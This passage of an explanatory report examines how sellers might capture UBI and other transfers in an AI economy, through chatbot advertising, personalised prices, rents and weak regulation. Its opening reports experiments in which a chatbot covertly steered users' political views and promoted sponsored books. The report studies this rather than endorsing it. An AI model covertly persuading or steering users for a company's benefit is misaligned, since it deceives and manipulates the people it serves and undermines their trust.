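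Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. Support for a UBI of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. The single open conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations and shifted support for the UBI by 21 points.

The hidden version failed partly because the assistant had few chances to bring up UBI. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw UBI mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. Low exposure doesn't fully explain the failure, though, because the estimated effect on people who did get the message was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

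The 21-point shift may not last, because people answered the questions immediately after the conversation. In a separate test with the same participants, a chatbot that spoke favourably about social media shifted their views by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect was down to 0.10 three weeks later.

This experiment suggests that a company running a popular chatbot would struggle to secretly change what the public thinks of a benefit programme, which would be a form of political capture. The company might also lose customers, since people in the hidden-persuasion group found the assistant more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

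The results are a weaker guide to purchases. Many more people ask a chatbot what to buy than ask it about UBI. Salvi and colleagues cite surveys in which 30% to 45% of US consumers used generative AI to research and compare products. A chatbot that favours a sponsor therefore doesn't have to raise the subject itself. It also has to persuade the customer only at the moment of purchase, whereas a change in political opinion has to last until the next survey or election. Sellers can also see which sales pitches work and repeat them.

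Other differences make purchases harder to influence. Unlike a survey respondent, a buyer has to spend money and can compare prices or return the product. Sales rose by 10% and 16% in the trials in real shops, far less than the tripling in the book experiment. This is partly because getting someone to switch between two similar books is easier than creating a sale.

### Advertising inside chatbots

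OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is less than a dollar a year per weekly user, which is small for a service this size, but the business is growing fast. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the number of countries with ads at 89, while The Information counts 83.

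Sam Altman once called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as a last resort. OpenAI now argues that ads help pay for the free version of ChatGPT. The free version benefits people who can't afford a subscription, but it also makes people with less money more likely to see the ads.

The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reported that OpenAI promises to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers and not to let them influence what it says. The book experiment suggests that this promise matters a great deal, because listing sponsored books first barely changed what people chose, and the large effects appeared only when the model itself promoted them. Separate ads could still work better than random sponsorship did in that experiment, because real advertisers can choose who sees them.

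Google seems to be preparing something similar for its own chatbot. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind job listing describes ads for Gemini based on users' conversations. Someone who asks Gemini how to make $40 last until Friday reveals how much money they have and when they expect more. A supermarket could use this to offer them cheap food, or a lender to offer them an expensive advance.

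### Personalised prices

Sellers can also use AI and personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing. In theory, this could leave buyers better or worse off, depending on how sellers use the data.

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, published early findings on companies that supply pricing tools. The tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and abandoned shopping baskets. The suppliers had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothes shops. The FTC's staff relied largely on hypothetical examples and did not measure how many people had paid more. In one example, a shop works out that a customer is a new parent and shows her more expensive baby thermometers first. If the shop charges everyone the same price for each thermometer, it may be steering her towards a more expensive one,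 but it is not personalising the price.

The best-known price tests were on Instacart, a US grocery delivery service. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups published an investigation in which 437 volunteers in four cities looked up the same products from the same shops at the same time. About three quarters of the products had more than one price. On average, the highest price was 13% above the lowest, and for some products it was as much as 23% above.

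Instacart replied that retailers were testing prices on random groups of customers and did not use personal data to set them. The investigation did not show otherwise. Two weeks after it came out, Instacart stopped letting retailers run such tests on its service.

A seller that tests prices by varying them at random among shoppers learns how far it can raise a price before customers leave. It could then charge everyone more for the products whose prices shoppers don't check. The random differences are not themselves personalised pricing, and a shopper who pays extra for eggs may pay less for cereal.

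*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (Dubé and Misra, 2023) provides much better evidence on who gains and who loses. The researchers worked with ZipRecruiter, a website where businesses advertise jobs. In 2015 the company offered nearly 8,000 potential new customers random monthly prices between $19 and $399 (its usual price was $99). Dubé and Misra used the responses to predict how much each type of customer would pay, then tested personalised prices on other new customers.

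Personalised prices raised expected profit by 19% compared with the most profitable single price. More than 60% of customers gained because they would pay less than that single price, but the others would pay more, and their losses outweighed the gains. The comparison also makes personalised pricing look slightly better for customers, because the most profitable single price was far above the earlier price of $99. A customer could count as a winner and still pay more than before.

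Personalised pricing can help poorer buyers because they are often the first to stop buying when a price rises, which gives sellers a reason to charge them less. In 2025 Amazon charged Americans on SNAP or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, $6.99 a month for Prime instead of the usual $14.99. A seller that had to charge everyone the same might choose the higher price and lose these customers.

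But what people will pay also depends on what else they can buy. In 2012 the Wall Street Journal found that the office supplies chain Staples showed lower online prices to people who seemed to live near a competitor's shop. Areas that saw the discounts tended to have higher incomes than areas that didn't. This could happen without Staples targeting poor people. A person on benefits without a car might likewise pay more because she can't easily reach other shops, even though she has less money.

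### What about people on benefits?

None of these experiments reports how people on benefits responded compared with everyone else. Fang and colleagues come closest. They found that AI raised sales most among newer, less active and lower-spending customers. Someone who spends little on one website may be well off and shop elsewhere, but if these customers tend to be poor, the result could mean that AI is better at selling to people on benefits, or that it helps them more.

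The debt-collection study by Choi and colleagues points the other way, since AI callers fell furthest behind human callers when borrowers had low credit scores. But the AI callers were primitive by today's standards, and asking someone to repay a debt is different from offering them something they might want.

The newer shopping experiments left out the cases that matter most here. Many of Tannenbaum's sites sold things like furniture and hotel stays, and Javo did not ask about financial hardship or try to infer it. That was responsible, but it means we can't learn from the trial what would happen if a less scrupulous company trained an AI to look for people who were short of money and contact them on the day their benefit arrived.

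Researchers would need to follow the same people's total spending for months to see whether AI raises it or only shifts it between shops, and whether people get worse value. Online retailers that accept SNAP cards could do much of this with their own records by randomly choosing which SNAP customers see an AI sales agent.

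## Would more be captured if most people lived on transfers?

If most people lived on transfers, sellers would probably capture more of that money through the price of land and other things that machines can't make more of. For most other goods, the share they capture could rise or fall. These conclusions draw on data from existing programmes, economic models and argument.

### How the conditions would change

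A transfer pushes up rents when it adds to people's income, but in a post-labor economy it would mostly replace wages. Suppose every household in a city loses a wage of $2,000 a month and receives a UBI of $2,000 instead. Households can afford the same rent as before, so demand doesn't rise and landlords have no reason to charge more than they do today. But rents would have collapsed without the UBI, so landlords still gain a great deal from it.

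Giving everyone the same amount could help a seller with no competitors. Suppose an app costs nothing to supply and has ten potential users. Five would pay up to $30 and five would pay up to $18. If the developer has to set a single price, it earns the most by charging $18, which brings in $180 and leaves five users paying $12 less than they were willing to. If all ten had the same income and would pay up to $24, the developer would charge $24 and leave them with no gain.

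People's tastes would still differ, so a barber who knew that everybody got $2,000 a month wouldn't know what they would pay for a haircut. Some colleges and landlords have set their prices by the size of a subsidy, but recipients could spend those subsidies on only one thing.

Public payment dates seem to matter mainly when a seller can collect the money before the recipient decides how to spend it. US grocers don't raise prices when SNAP benefits arrive, but Moneyline in South Africa could take its loan instalments as soon as a grant came in.

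Without wages, people couldn't earn back the money they lose on a bad purchase, so each one would harm them more. More people would have to borrow, but they might also become more careful with their money, and no study shows which effect would be stronger.

People living on transfers would have more time to be careful with money. The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found in 2007 that older Americans paid less for the same groceries than middle-aged ones, partly because they shopped more often. People without jobs could also spend an afternoon getting a refund. But they would have more time for betting sites and companion apps, and nobody has measured whether the extra time would save them more money than it cost them.

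Finally, recipients would become firms' main customers. They would lose the protection of paying the same prices as wage earners, but firms that now ignore poor customers would have to compete for them. In northern Canada, where many grocery customers already lived largely on government money, higher child benefits raised food prices mainly in communities with only one store. Competition may therefore matter more than the source of customers' income.

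### Cheap goods and scarce goods

Competition should make firms pass on most of their savings from AI to customers when rivals can copy a product and make more of it. A company with a patent, or with the only AI model that can do a job, could keep more of the savings.

A flat beside the park is scarce because nobody can copy it. Status goods are scarce for a different reason. A place at the most exclusive school, for example, is valuable partly because most people can't have one. As other things get cheaper, people may use the money they save to bid against each other for these goods.

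*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows with a theoretical model that whether cheaper machine-made goods lead households to pay more rent depends on how much they spend on those goods in total. In a hypothetical city with a fixed number of homes, every household rents and has $2,000 a month. Each spends $1,000 on machine-made goods, $600 on rent and $400 on other things. AI then halves the price of machine-made goods, and households split whatever they don't spend on these goods between rent and other things in the same proportions as before.

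| Machine-made goods bought after the price halves | Spending on them | Rent | Other things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount as before | $500 | $900 | $600 |
| Twice as much | $1,000 | $600 | $400 |
| Three times as much | $1,500 | $300 | $200 |

If households buy the same amount, they save $500, and landlords take $300 of that by charging more for the same homes, but if households buy twice as much, rents don't change. So cheaper goods raise rents only when people start to have enough of them. Food has followed this pattern in rich countries, where people spend a much smaller share of their income on it than they did a century ago. We don't know whether the same would happen with robot servants or personalised films.

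Redistribution doesn't necessarily raise rents. In Song's model, moving money from one person to another raises the price of a scarce good only if the recipient would spend more of an extra dollar on it than the payer would. If rich people would otherwise have spent the money on city property, taxing them to fund a UBI could leave property prices unchanged.

Tenants may also have to compete with AI systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grows. For example, a data centre could pay more for electricity than households can afford. The UBI would then buy less, even if nobody set out to exploit its recipients.

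Allowing more building is one way cities could keep scarce goods such as housing from absorbing so much income. In many places, planning rules limit the number of homes more than a shortage of land does, and landlords capture much less of a transfer when housing supply responds quickly to demand.

People without jobs could also move. Someone who doesn't need to live near an employer can look for a home in a much larger area, as many retired people do, so landlords in expensive cities would have less power over them. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz warn, in a passage quoted in *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, that rich owners may take the best places near the centre and leave workers with longer commutes, but few people would commute in a post-labor economy. Being able to move helps less if friends, family and good hospitals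 are all in the expensive city.

A fixed supply doesn't guarantee high prices. In Song's model, the owners of a fixed stock of computer chips eventually earn almost nothing if better technology lets the same chips do more while demand stays the same. They keep earning a lot only if the chips put a hard limit on how much AI can produce.

### Where the captured money goes

The state taxes part of what sellers capture, and the owners get the rest. Suppose sellers capture $600 of each person's $2,000 monthly UBI. If the state taxes this gain at 50% and pays the revenue back to recipients, each gets $300 back. If recipients also own the firms in equal shares, each gets the other $300 as dividends and loses nothing overall. If they own nothing, each loses $300 a month, which the owners can use to buy more land and shares.

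Ownership is currently very unequal. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite a Gini coefficient above 0.9 for the ownership of US public stock, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. They argue that policies are most likely to reduce inequality permanently if they spread the income from capital, including computing power and robots. The state could give everyone a share of that capital, or pay a UBI out of capital taxes and raise it as capital income grows. A UBI that rose only with consumer prices would shrink as a share of the economy.

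Even a generous UBI can leave people without land far behind in the competition for housing. Suppose everyone buys machine-made goods and then spends half of their remaining money on housing. In Song's model, someone who owns no land but has an average income from other sources would then get half as much housing as the average person, because landowners also have rents to spend on their own homes.

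Taxes can recover some of the captured money. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish the normal return that investors need from rents, which are any return above that. A high tax on the normal return discourages investment, but a tax on rents does not. Land is the clearest case, because taxing its unimproved value doesn't reduce the amount of land. Captured money, as defined here, is also a rent, so in theory the state could take nearly all of it without reducing supply. In practice it is hard to tell an overcharge from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

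Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue once wages shrink. Such taxes recover captured money slowly, because the firms' owners pay them only when they spend it. Transfer recipients would also pay them whenever they shopped.

### What a UBI does to firms' incentives

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model to show why competing firms may replace too many workers with AI, even though they need customers with money. Suppose ten equal firms sell to each other's employees. Replacing one worker saves a firm $30,000 a year, but the worker then spends $40,000 less on the ten firms' products. The firm loses only a tenth of those sales, or $4,000, so it comes out $26,000 ahead. If every firm does the same, each saves $30,000 but loses $40,000 in sales.

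A UBI raises each firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates. Profits go up, but the firm still gains $26,000 by replacing the worker. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because it takes the same percentage in both cases. A tax of $36,000 on each automated job would change it, because the firm would bear the full $40,000 of lost spending. Higher profits from a UBI could make the problem worse by attracting new firms, since each firm would bear a smaller share of the sales lost when it automates.

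The model is less informative about capture. Its basic version assumes that the firms' total output is fixed, so any UBI money people spend on their products goes entirely into higher prices. We would expect the opposite if AI made production cheap and easy to expand. The model also describes the transition to a post-labor economy better than the end of that transition, when there would be few wages left to lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their results do not cover every form of UBI. Payments that go only to displaced workers, for example, would narrow the gap between what is good for one firm and what is good for all of them.

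Ava Liu, a legal scholar at Harvard, argues in *Beyond Redistribution* that firms may automate more aggressively if they know the state will compensate the people they displace, while ownership stays concentrated. The model doesn't support this as a claim about a single firm's costs and sales, but the effect could still arise through politics, because voters who get a UBI may object less to automation. Liu also points out that Sam Altman's proposed American Equity Fund, paid for by taxes on land and companies, would provide only about $13,500 a year after ten years.

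### Competition or revenue?

A government that pays its UBI out of AI profits also has a reason to protect those profits. In *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, Nayebi (2025) estimates what it would take to pay every US adult $12,000 a year this way, which would cost about 11% of GDP. AI would have to make automated tasks about five to six times as productive as earlier automation did. If the public's share of the profits rose from about 15% to 33%, roughly three times would be enough. Monopoly makes the UBI easier to fund because competition turns profits into lower prices.

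Suppose an AI monopoly overcharges the public by $100 billion a year and the state takes a third of this as tax. Breaking up the monopoly would save customers $100 billion but leave the state with $33 billion less for the UBI. Recipients would be better off as long as more than a third of the savings reached them. Nayebi's model doesn't include these savings, because it covers whether the state can afford the payment but not what the payment would buy. Politicians might overlook them too, since voters notice a cut in their UBI more easily than a price that failed to fall. The monopoly could then defend itself by saying that it funds everyone's income.

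### Would recipients lose political power?

Firms that depend on transfers lobby over them. US grocers have publicly supported SNAP, and for-profit colleges fought rules that threatened their access to student aid. If nearly all consumer spending came from a UBI, we would expect supermarkets and landlords to campaign for a larger payment and against rent limits and advertising rules. Recipients would gain from campaigns for a larger payment but might lose from those against regulation.

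The firms with most to gain from a larger UBI might be too weak to win it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect many businesses that sell to ordinary people to fade away as their customers lose their income. Landlords and energy companies would do better, because they could sell to AI companies instead. The AI companies would pay much of the tax that funds a UBI, so they would have a reason to oppose it. They could also argue that countries that tax them will fall behind countries that don't. All of this is argument, and it assumes that governments fail to replace people's wages.

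Recipients would have fewer ways to put pressure on firms and politicians. Kulveit and colleagues point out that unions lose their leverage when employers can use AI instead, and people without jobs cannot strike. Investment might also stop depending on their savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes a point at which the income from machines is enough to pay for further automation. Until then, investment draws partly on workers' savings, but afterwards the machines' owners could keep expanding without them. The result is theoretical, and Edhan and Hellman do not estimate when this would happen.

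The state might need its citizens less as well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have been responsive partly because they depend on people's taxes, work and military service. If tax revenue came from AI companies instead, governments would have less reason to be responsive. A government that paid everyone's income would also have a new way to pressure them, such as delaying payments to people who joined a protest.

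Oil states provide some evidence, because their governments also get much of their money from something other than their citizens' work. Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. Oman expanded public services and cut child mortality from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per person in a public fund.

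So a government that doesn't need taxes from its citizens may neglect those citizens, but it doesn't have to. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not, which is encouraging for today's democracies. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made the comparison with Oman, think some autocracies are generous because they face the threat of revolt. Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and armed drones could remove this threat, but there is no data yet to test that prediction.

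*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI advances without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because a country with failing institutions and angry voters might struggle to keep building data centres.

### What pensioners show

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep a transfer without working. They do little paid work and can't threaten to strike, yet they receive some of the largest transfers in most rich countries. In 2005 President George W. Bush proposed moving part of US workers' pension contributions into private accounts. His party controlled both houses of Congress, but the plan never came to a vote. Older Americans vote more than younger ones, and politicians of both parties are afraid to offend them.

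A UBI would lack some of the support that pensions have. Pensioners can say that they paid in for decades, and workers have a selfish reason to protect pensions they hope to receive. Workers also pay for most pensions, so the money doesn't depend on a few companies. Even so, votes may not be enough to protect a benefit when money runs short. Greece cut its pensions repeatedly after 2010, when it needed loans from other European governments and the IMF. But a UBI would go to every voter, so no party could win an election by promising to abolish it only for other people.

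Recipients can also defend a transfer successfully and still lose part of it to sellers. Older Americans have defended Medicare for decades, yet MedPAC estimates that its private plans cost the government far more than traditional Medicare would. Members value some of what the extra money buys, which makes the rest harder to recover. If a politician tries to pay the insurers less, they will probably tell members that their health cover is under attack.

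## Which rules on sellers, and which tools for buyers, would limit capture?

Even recipients who can prevent cuts to their transfers need protection from the firms they buy from. Governments have tried keeping creditors from taking benefits, capping prices and banning manipulation, but sellers have found ways around most of the rules that have existed long enough to judge. Buyers may soon have software that shops for them.

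### Keeping creditors away from benefits

In South Africa, Moneyline could take its loan instalments before grant recipients had spent anything. US law tries to prevent this for Social Security, the public pension and disability insurance. 42 U.S.C. § 407 bars recipients from signing over future payments and bars creditors from seizing them. A later law can override it only by referring to it explicitly.

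The protection continues after the money reaches a bank. In a 1973 Supreme Court case, a man named Wilkes had received welfare in New Jersey and agreed to repay it. When he got a lump sum in federal disability benefits, the welfare board sued for the money in his account. The court ruled against the board and called the law's language "all-inclusive" (opinion on FindLaw). Even so, banks often froze whole accounts when a creditor sent a court order, and recipients had to prove the money was exempt. Since 2011 a Treasury rule has required banks to check for federal benefits paid in over the previous two months and leave that amount available.

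Some creditors can still collect. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 79-4* lists exceptions for federal taxes, child support and alimony, and the agency's staff manual adds court-ordered payments to crime victims. Congress has also let the Treasury withhold part of a benefit to recover federal student loans, so a person who borrowed for a worthless course could still be repaying the loan from her pension.

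It is hard to measure how much the law saves recipients, because it has covered all of them since the 1930s and there is no uncovered group to compare them with. Its main weakness is that recipients can authorise almost any payment once the money is in their account. According to the Social Security Administration manual, ordinary bank fees do not count as signing over a benefit, even when the bank withdraws them automatically. In 2002 a federal appeals court let Washington Mutual use customers' benefits to cover overdrafts, reasoning that the customers had agreed to this when they opened their accounts.

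Lenders have designed products that exploit the same weakness. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2008 that some had benefits deposited into accounts they controlled, deducted the loan payment and gave the borrower the rest. Several large banks offered "deposit advances", loans they collected from the customer's next deposit. The Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, calculated in 2011 that nearly a quarter of these borrowers were on Social Security. Most of these banks dropped the product after regulators warned them about it in 2013.

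### Caps on the cost of borrowing

A US payday lender typically charges about $15 for every $100 it lends for two weeks, an annual rate of around 390%. The Military Lending Act of 2006 caps the rate for service members and their families at 36%, including most fees. Under that cap, the lender could charge $1.38 for the same loan. A cap like this could stop price capture and keep lenders from steering people into loans they will regret. But $1.38 doesn't cover the cost of processing a small loan, let alone the risk of default, so payday lenders mostly stop lending to people the cap protects.

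Researchers disagree about whether this helps borrowers. Carrell and Zinman (2014) found that US Air Force personnel did their jobs worse where they could get payday loans. Carter and Skimmyhorn (2017) studied soldiers before and after the military cap and found no significant effect on their careers or credit records.

Studies of civilians are also divided. Melzer (2011) found that access to payday loans made it harder for families to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. But Zinman (2010) found that some borrowers switched to overdrafts and late bill payments when Oregon capped rates in 2007. Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff (2016) found a similar shift to pawnshops and other expensive credit after states banned payday loans. In 2021, Illinois capped rates on nearly all consumer loans at 36%. Bolen, Elliehausen and Miller (2023) estimate that the number of instalment loans to people with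 poor credit fell by more than a third, while the average loan got larger. Most of the borrowers they surveyed wanted the option to return to their old lender.

A strict cap therefore stops payday lenders from capturing benefits, but some of the money goes to banks as overdraft fees instead. A narrower rule that limits repeat loans might do better. Borrowers in a study by Allcott and co-authors (2022) mostly knew how likely they were to borrow again, and the researchers calculate that such a limit would help them, whereas banning payday loans would harm them.

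Limits on hidden fees have a better record than caps on the whole price. A 2009 law restricted what US credit-card companies could charge for late payments and for going over a credit limit. Agarwal and co-authors (2015) estimate that the law saved borrowers $11.9 billion a year, with the largest savings among people with poor credit. They found no sign that the companies raised interest rates or lent less to make up for the lost fees.

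Lenders have escaped rate caps by changing the terms of their loans or the law they lend under. The Defense Department's original rules for loans to service members covered payday loans of up to 91 days, so some lenders offered slightly longer ones, until the department extended the rules to most consumer credit in 2015. After Ohio capped payday loans at 28% in 2008, lenders registered under the state's mortgage law and kept lending. Others work with a bank in a state that has no cap, because federal law lets the bank charge its home state's rates across the country. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the app company MoneyLion, alleging that its monthly membership fees pushed loans to service members above the 36% cap.

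### The same price for people on benefits

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme gives more than 700,000 people individual budgets for equipment and support. A seller who learns that the scheme is paying for a shower chair may quote a higher price. To prevent this, the scheme's code of conduct now forbids providers from charging participants more than other customers for the same goods without a reasonable justification. The scheme also limits the price of many services.

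Nobody seems to have measured whether participants pay less as a result. Enforcement depends on finding out what other customers paid, which is easy for a mattress with an advertised price but hard for a wheelchair adapted for one person. A seller can also raise the price for everyone, add paperwork to justify a higher charge, or sell participants a slightly different model.

The US price rules for shops that depend on WIC vouchers rest on a similar idea, and they seem to have worked in Los Angeles. Both approaches need enough customers who spend their own money. If nearly everyone lived on the same payment, a ban on charging recipients more than other customers would protect almost nobody, because there would be hardly any other customers to compare them with.

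### The European rules on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act limits steering. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation" in a way that distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause bans deceptive or manipulative techniques that meet the same test of harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

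The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory loans at people in poor areas who are in financial trouble. But the requirement that harm be significant leaves a large gap. AI makes it profitable to sell people things that earn the seller only $10, and a court may not regard the loss of €10 as significant. The Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time, so a regulator could add up one person's repeated losses. It would be harder to use the article against a company that took €10 once from each of a million people.

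There is little enforcement to learn from. Many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would apply the Act, and no regulator was known to have fined anyone under Article 5 by the end of that year. A company can also argue that its system only made relevant offers, and this would be hard to disprove if its chatbot were as truthful as those in the book experiment.

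On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a broader law, the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would apply whether or not a seller uses AI. It would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, which dates from 2005, and add nearly twenty specific duties for online business, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal covers manipulative design, addictive features, subscriptions, personalised pricing and AI agents that act for consumers. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so it could change a great deal before it becomes law.

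Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission estimates the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, or about €30 per EU resident, including the value of lost time. She works for the campaign group European Digital Rights and welcomes much of the proposal, but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect people well from personalised prices and AI agents.

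### American laws on pricing by algorithm

US states have moved faster on prices than on manipulation. *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026), by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts more than 100 state and federal bills on data-driven pricing in 2026. Three states passed broad laws against using personal data to set individual prices.

| State | Sellers and goods | Main ban | Starts | Who can enforce it |
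|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food sold by large shops and delivery services | Using personal data to raise a price | October 2026 | Attorney general, after giving the firm 45 days to fix the problem |
| Connecticut | All retail goods and food delivery | Setting personalised prices | February 2027 | Attorney general |
| New Jersey | Groceries, including household and pet supplies | Varying prices with personal data, up or down | August 2027 | Attorney general and customers, who can claim triple damages |

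New York State has required a notice on personalised prices since 2025. PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* reports that the state legislature passed a ban in June 2026, with penalties of up to $20,000 for repeat violations. Smalley's (2026) *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by mid-November. Seattle adopted a ban in October, and New York City's council approved one on 12 November by 44 votes to 5.

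Other attempts failed. California's bill passed both houses but missed the deadline for a final vote (Novak, 2026, *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*). Colorado's governor vetoed a bill that covered both prices and wages. Inside Privacy's *Dynamic Pricing* calls the bill overly broad.

We can't yet tell whether any of these bans lowers what people pay, because Maryland's law had been in force for just two months at the start of December. It's also unclear how common the practice is. The FTC didn't order companies to answer questions about it until October 2026, when it sent orders to nine, including Uber, Walmart and Target. A shopper sees only her own price, so a violation can be hard to notice without a large test like the one on Instacart.

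All these laws allow discounts, which protects offers such as Amazon's cheaper Prime membership for people on SNAP or Medicaid but also gives sellers a way round some of the laws. A shop that wants to charge a tired new parent $25 for nappies and everyone else $20 can list them at $25 and send a $5 coupon to every customer except the parent. Consumer Reports' *New York City expected to become the second city in the nation* gives a similar example for the city's bill, which would still let shops use purchase histories to decide who gets a discount. New Jersey's law is stricter because it requires discounts to have public conditions and apply uniformly.

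The New York City bill also lets shops vary prices with local supply and demand. Consumer Reports warns that they could then charge more for grocery delivery in a neighbourhood with few shops and poor public transport. As with Staples' online discounts, people on benefits could pay more even if the seller knew nothing about their income.

Other laws target software that helps competitors set prices together. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software added an average of $70 a month to rents where landlords used it. Since January 2026, California has restricted pricing tools that use competitors' data, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. From July 2027, New Jersey will ban landlords from using an algorithm to coordinate rents, and DLA Piper's *From rent to retail* (2026) counts New Jersey as the fourth state with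 a law on these tools.

For people who live on transfers, the rent laws could matter more than the grocery laws, because sellers are most likely to capture a large share of transfers in housing. But the rent laws only restore competition between landlords and don't relieve a shortage of homes.

### Making advisers loyal

Lawyers and trustees have to put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own. Legal scholars including Jack Balkin, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed similar duties for companies that hold people's data, and lawmakers could extend them to AI systems that advise people on what to buy. An assistant with this duty could not let an airline's payments lead it to recommend a flight that costs twice as much. The duty would prohibit steering by advisers, but not by shops that openly sell their own goods.

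The best evidence comes from human financial advisers. US brokers often earn higher commissions for selling worse versions of variable annuities, a retirement product. In 2016 the government adopted a rule that would have made brokers put retirement savers' interests first. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) found that sales of high-cost annuities fell by 52% after the government proposed the rule, partly because insurers offered more low-cost ones. The industry sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018.

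Telling customers about a conflict of interest works less well. In a laboratory experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), advisers who had to reveal that they earned more when a client guessed too high gave more exaggerated advice than advisers who could keep this secret. The clients who were told made too little allowance for the bias. Similarly, labels and a warning had no clear effect on what readers chose in the book experiment.

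A duty of loyalty is hard to reconcile with advertising. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen argue that a company can't be truly loyal to its users while its shareholders profit from selling access to them. The conflict can arise even without deliberate bias. In 2014, the default settings on several British energy price comparison websites hid tariffs that paid the sites no commission. An assistant with the same defaults could honestly recommend the best tariff it displayed and still miss a cheaper one that was hidden.

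Banning commissions removes the conflict of interest, but someone else then has to pay for the advice. Britain banned them for most investment advice in 2013, and many advisers then dropped clients with little money to invest. AI advice costs far less to provide, so the problem should be smaller, but a household with no wage may still choose a free assistant over one that charges $20 a month. The state could pay for an independent assistant for people who receive transfers, much as some governments fund debt advice.

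Companies could also avoid the duty by calling their system a sales tool. Regulators could respond by testing what the system does. They could give it the same shopping request with and without a sponsor and compare its recommendations, as researchers already do. The test would work only if the system treated the regulator like any other customer.

### What happens when buyers see the full price

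Many sellers add compulsory fees late in a purchase, a practice called drip pricing. In a large 2015 experiment, the ticket marketplace StubHub showed some customers the full price from the start and showed others the fees only at checkout. *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (Foy, 2021) reports that customers who saw the fees late spent about 21% more.

Customers who saw the full price upfront bought fewer tickets and chose cheaper seats. The choice of seat explains at least 28% of the fall in revenue, according to *Price Salience and Product Choice*, which reports the experiment. Showing fees late made prices harder to compare, which led people to pick seats they otherwise wouldn't have. After the experiment StubHub went back to showing fees late, which suggests that a seller won't show full prices upfront voluntarily when delaying the fees earns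 more. Since May 2025 a federal rule has required sellers of event tickets and short-term lodging to advertise the full price.

Software can do something similar for prices the rule doesn't cover. In another experiment, 1,608 people bought gift cards in an online market with $15 from the researchers. Fees revealed late in the purchase raised the average price they paid for identical cards by about 10%. An automated assistant that pointed out cheaper identical cards made overpaying 63% less common. It saved buyers enough that sellers would have earned more by showing the full price from the start.

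### A market in which half the buyers have an assistant

An assistant that helps one buyer may help less when every buyer has one, because sellers will change their prices. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) studies this with a simulation in which language models play both customers and companies.

In each simulated market, 200 people need a rental car for a day, and six companies compete for them. The companies advertise a daily rate of about $70, although a rental costs them $80, and make up the difference with two fees in the small print:

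- A refuelling charge of up to $15 applies if the car comes back without enough petrol. The renter has to go to a petrol station to avoid it, so software can't help much.
- An add-on package of up to $12 is already ticked. An assistant can cancel it online before a deadline.

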